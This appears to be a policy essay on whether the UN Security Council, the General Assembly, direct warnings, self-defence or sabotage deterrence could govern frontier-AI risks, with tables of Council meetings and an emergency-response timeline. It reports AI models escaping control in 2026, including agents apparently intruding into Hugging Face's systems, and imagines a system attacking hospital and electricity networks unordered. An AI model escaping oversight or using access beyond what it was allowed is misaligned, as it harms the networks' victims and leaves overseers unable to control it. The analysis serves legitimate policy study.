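| Market coalition | Each participating government | Companies that sell in its markets | Independent auditors and shared testing centres | Loss of the combined market | A government repeals its own rule |
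| Bilateral channel | The two governments | Neither, beyond a political promise | Each side, with its own intelligence | None, except the other side's distrust | It stops answering |
| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign | Nobody, in law | An external auditor whom the company hires | Bad publicity, and perhaps a case for deceiving customers | The company withdraws its promise |

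## Whether a central body could decide in time

A binding Security Council resolution would apply to every government at once, which no market rule or chip control can do. But it would help only if the Council adopted it soon enough. The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, and by early December 2026 it had adopted no binding measure on AI safety.

### The Council's record since 2023

| Date | Who called it | What took place | Decision |
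|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | First formal meeting on AI | None |
| December 2024 | United States | Second formal meeting | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | None |
| 31 December 2025 | Slovenia | Joint statement by four members | None by the Council |
| 2 September 2026 | Council members | Informal dialogue | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI | None |
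| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Open debate on technology and conflict | None reported |

Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, gives the dates of the first two meetings in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). According to The Straits Times, China said in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people. At the 2025 debate, Bengio said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

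Slovenia wrote the December 2025 statement as its two-year term on the Council ended. Only France, Denmark and Greece joined, so it was not an act of the Council. The four countries promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work, which in diplomatic language means that they would keep following the issue. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

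The informal dialogue of 2 September 2026 was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Council could not have adopted a resolution there because it was not a formal meeting. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) reports that Latvia chose a similar theme for November. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call two months earlier, but the debate he chaired was mostly about drones, disinformation and peacekeeping. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) describes speakers' hopes and fears but no decision.

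Security Council meetings are easy to arrange. The presidency rotates monthly among the members, and no permanent member can veto the agenda. Many presidents use their month to hold a debate on a subject they care about, but the next president has another subject. In 2025, the Stimson Center reports, Slovenia suggested regular briefings on AI, which would have made attention to the subject depend less on who was presiding. Russia replied that the Council would be duplicating work under way elsewhere in the UN.

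New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls the UN Security Council "aware but unwired". In *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, it says the Council has no regular access to technical experts and has not worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace. A new subsidiary body would need the permanent members' agreement, which does not exist, so the Center recommends recurring briefings and better use of existing expert groups.

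The Center also argues that the debates are useful in themselves, because governments that keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control" may gradually turn it into customary law. That could happen, but the talks on autonomous weapons show how slow the process is. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Mark Leon Goldberg of the podcast Global Dispatches that the UN took up the subject in 2013. Thirteen years later, governments still have no treaty on it.

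### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France called the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said he requested the meeting because models had escaped control that summer and entered companies' systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). He asked, among other things, how governments could evaluate and verify models as fast as developers improve them.

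France also had to show that this was the Council's business. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A European diplomat gave another reason, telling The Straits Times that algorithms reacting to each other might one day start a war.

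The biological argument is legally safer, since the Council has treated the spread of biological weapons as a threat to the peace for decades. Loss of control is less familiar because there may be no hostile state or group behind it. But in September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had caused it on purpose. It could make the same finding about a runaway AI system if its members wanted to.

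The invited speakers asked for rather different things:

- Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of weaknesses, Xinhua reports.
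- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Amodei also told the Council that loss of control was serious enough to concern it, not only economy and technology ministries. Yet most of these requests do not need a Security Council decision. A national regulator, or an agency that governments have yet to create, would issue licences, and almost any body that developers and governments trust can set standards. Bengio disputed the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. If he is right, the companies could slow down before any government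 votes.

The United States and Russia both resisted a larger role for the Council. Kratsios warned that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted an inclusive, consensus-based dialogue among governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He may have been objecting that the Council has only fifteen members and had just heard from three chief executives. Barrot urged governments to write rules together under the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that preventing disasters could not be left to the companies. The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

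The problem existed despite widespread interest in AI. During the General Assembly's debate that week, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

### Why the veto matters so much for AI

The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, China hosts DeepSeek and its domestic rivals, and France hosts Mistral. All three countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so an order to stop almost any leading developer would need the agreement of its host government. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes binding measures, so the United States could veto a sanctions resolution about a training run in Texas.

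If the host agrees, it can stop the run itself, and a Council resolution would mainly reassure other countries that the halt was real and would last.

The Council is least able to act where action would matter most, against developers in countries that have a veto or a powerful ally. It could act more freely against developers in other countries, but those countries probably import their chips, so the United States and its allies could already put pressure on them without a Council vote.

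Measures the Council has adopted still depend on its members continuing to agree. Between 2006 and 2017 the Council repeatedly and unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile programmes. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The sanctions remained in force, but the Council lost its main independent source of information on who was breaking them. Great powers that agreed to inspect AI data centres through the Council could later disagree in the same way.

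### When the Council made rules for everyone

Defenders of the Council answer that it moves quickly when the great powers want the same thing. On 12 September 2001, a day after the attacks on New York and Washington, it condemned them and recognised the right of self-defence. On 28 September it adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously, in a meeting of about five minutes. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money, deny them refuge and report on its progress within ninety days.

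Resolution 1540 took longer. President Bush proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted it in April 2004, also unanimously. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them.

In both resolutions, the Council declared a general danger to be a threat to the peace and told all governments to change their laws, without naming a guilty country. The permanent members could accept this because the rules targeted groups that none of them wanted to protect.

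The Council could write similar rules for AI. Resolution 1540 already covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to develop biological weapons, because it bans non-state actors from developing them with any tool. A new resolution could add what Amodei asked for by requiring governments to make developers test their models for this danger and protect them from theft.

It could also deal with loss of control. Each state would have to name an office that answers warnings at any hour, make its developers report promptly when their systems enter other people's networks, keep the records that investigators need, and give some authority the legal power to shut a system down. Governments would write and apply these laws themselves, so the laws should be easier for Washington and Moscow to accept than a UN regulator.

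It is unclear whether the United States and China would accept these measures. The Trump administration has agreed to an incident channel with China, so it does not object to warnings as such. But the United States would have to impose new duties on its own companies, and Trump says no new AI regulation is necessary. Two of the permanent members would mainly be restraining their own leading industry, whereas in 2001 and 2004 the permanent members were mainly restraining other people.

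An AI resolution could also repeat the flaws of the earlier resolutions. India and Pakistan complained in 2004 that fifteen governments were legislating for everyone else. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments used it to justify broad laws against their opponents. If an order to suppress "dangerous AI" left that term undefined, a government could likewise use it to justify censoring chatbots.

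### An emergency in hours

Suppose an AI system in a data centre in one country starts breaking into hospital and electricity networks in two others without anyone ordering it to. The July attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how fast such a system might act. Stanciuc reports that the company's timeline records about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, or roughly 147 an hour.

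This scenario assumes the same pace, and that the victims trace the attack to the right data centre after ten hours. Ten hours is optimistic, because Hugging Face disclosed its attack on 16 July and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

| Response | Hour | Actions by then |
|---|---|---|
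| The host or developer notices and shuts the system down | 2 | 300 |
| A victim strikes back, claiming self-defence or necessity | 10 | 1,500 |
| A victim warns the host, which shuts the system down | 13 | 1,900 |
| The Council orders a shutdown | 34 | 5,000 |
| The General Assembly recommends one after a veto | 106 | 15,500 |

The first and third rows depend on guesses about how fast people would react. The Council's row gives it one day after the tracing, about as fast as it has ever acted, and the Assembly's row gives it three more days after a veto.

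#### Shutdown and direct warning

The quickest option is for the host state to shut the system down. This works if the state knows about the attack, has the legal power to act and is willing to use it, and if the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

A direct warning deals with the first of those conditions. The UN has run a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents since 2024, and members of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention keep contacts on call day and night. The government of a country whose hospital was attacked could use either within minutes of tracing the attack. It is less certain that the official who answers could get a data centre switched off in the middle of the night.

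The host may also have to give the warning, because its developer could notice the escape first. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. By September governments had negotiated a convention through the IAEA that obliges a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it came into force in October. This seems the best precedent for AI incidents, because a central organisation helped governments make a rule in months, and they could then warn each other without waiting for the organisation to decide.

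#### The Council and the General Assembly

The UN Security Council can meet within hours. It met on 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, and called for the invaders to withdraw. The Soviet Union could not veto the resolution because its delegate was boycotting the Council over China's seat. A modern host with a veto would probably attend and could use it.

A Council order would be most useful if the system had spread to other countries, because the first host could switch off only the copies on its own territory. The Council could require every state to find and stop the rest. By then even a reluctant permanent member might agree, particularly if its own hospitals were under attack.

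If a permanent member still blocked the Council, the General Assembly could take up the matter under "Uniting for Peace", a resolution it adopted in November 1950 after the Soviet delegate returned. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session, and permanent members cannot veto that request. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including force, but cannot order them.

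Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis on 30 October 1956, and the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November. Both countries soon stopped fighting, mainly because the United States threatened their finances. In 2022, five days after Russia's veto, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, and Russia ignored it. An Assembly vote on AI would show the host how isolated it was and might help a coalition justify closing its markets, but it would come much too late to stop the intrusions.

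#### Self-defence and necessity

The victims can always defend their own networks, and Hugging Face did so without needing anyone's authorisation. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told the Council that the company had used AI to fight off the attack, according to The Indian Express. He said it chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

A government that reached into the host's data centre to disable the system and claimed self-defence would have to show an armed attack. That is plausible if patients died but hard to argue if the system only copied files. The government would also have to explain why it could act on the territory of a state that had not attacked it. The United States and some others think this is lawful when the host is unwilling or unable to stop the attack, but many governments reject that view.

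Necessity fits better in one respect, because it applies even if the host state has done nothing wrong. Under the rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British territorial waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the tanker was not in another country, and necessity cannot excuse an illegal use of force. At most, necessity might cover a cyber operation that switched off the attacking system and damaged nothing else.

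Necessity also requires that the victim's action be the "only way", which it is not while the host is answering calls and able to act. A government that wanted to rely on necessity would therefore have to warn the host first and give it a short deadline, unless even an hour's wait would be too long. If it had traced the attack to the wrong data centre, it would have attacked an uninvolved party.

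### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states will act before an emergency. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain decisive control through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would act without authorisation from an international body.

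They argue that a state that builds superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, and that its rivals would find either result intolerable. Large AI projects are, in their view, hard to hide and easy to disrupt, so a rival could detect one and wreck it. If every government knows this, none gains by racing for dominance, and all have reason to settle for slower development that the others can observe.

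One clear advantage of the idea over the Council is that a permanent member cannot veto the sabotage of its own project. It may also describe what intelligence services would do anyway.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. A rival's training run is not an armed attack, so publicly threatening to bomb its data centre is probably illegal. A quiet cyber operation that does little damage might be legal, as Corn and Jensen argue, but a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

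The practical danger is escalation, because each side sees little of what the other is doing. A missile launch is visible, but AI improves gradually, and nobody has agreed when a project becomes intolerable. A government may therefore strike too early out of nervousness or too late out of caution. Training runs also fail by themselves, so a developer whose run collapsed might blame an innocent rival, and its government might retaliate. If both governments have nuclear weapons, a mistake over a data centre could escalate into nuclear war.

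Sabotage can also speed up the project it was meant to stop. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and twelve days later the Council unanimously condemned the raid, with American support. Later research suggests that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. A government whose AI project had been sabotaged could likewise move its chips underground, spread them across more sites and put them under army control.

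To reduce these risks, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke them, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance. Inspection would help most, since a government that can check a rival's data centre has less reason to attack it. But inspectors also learn where the data centre is vulnerable, so a state that expects sabotage will be reluctant to let them in.
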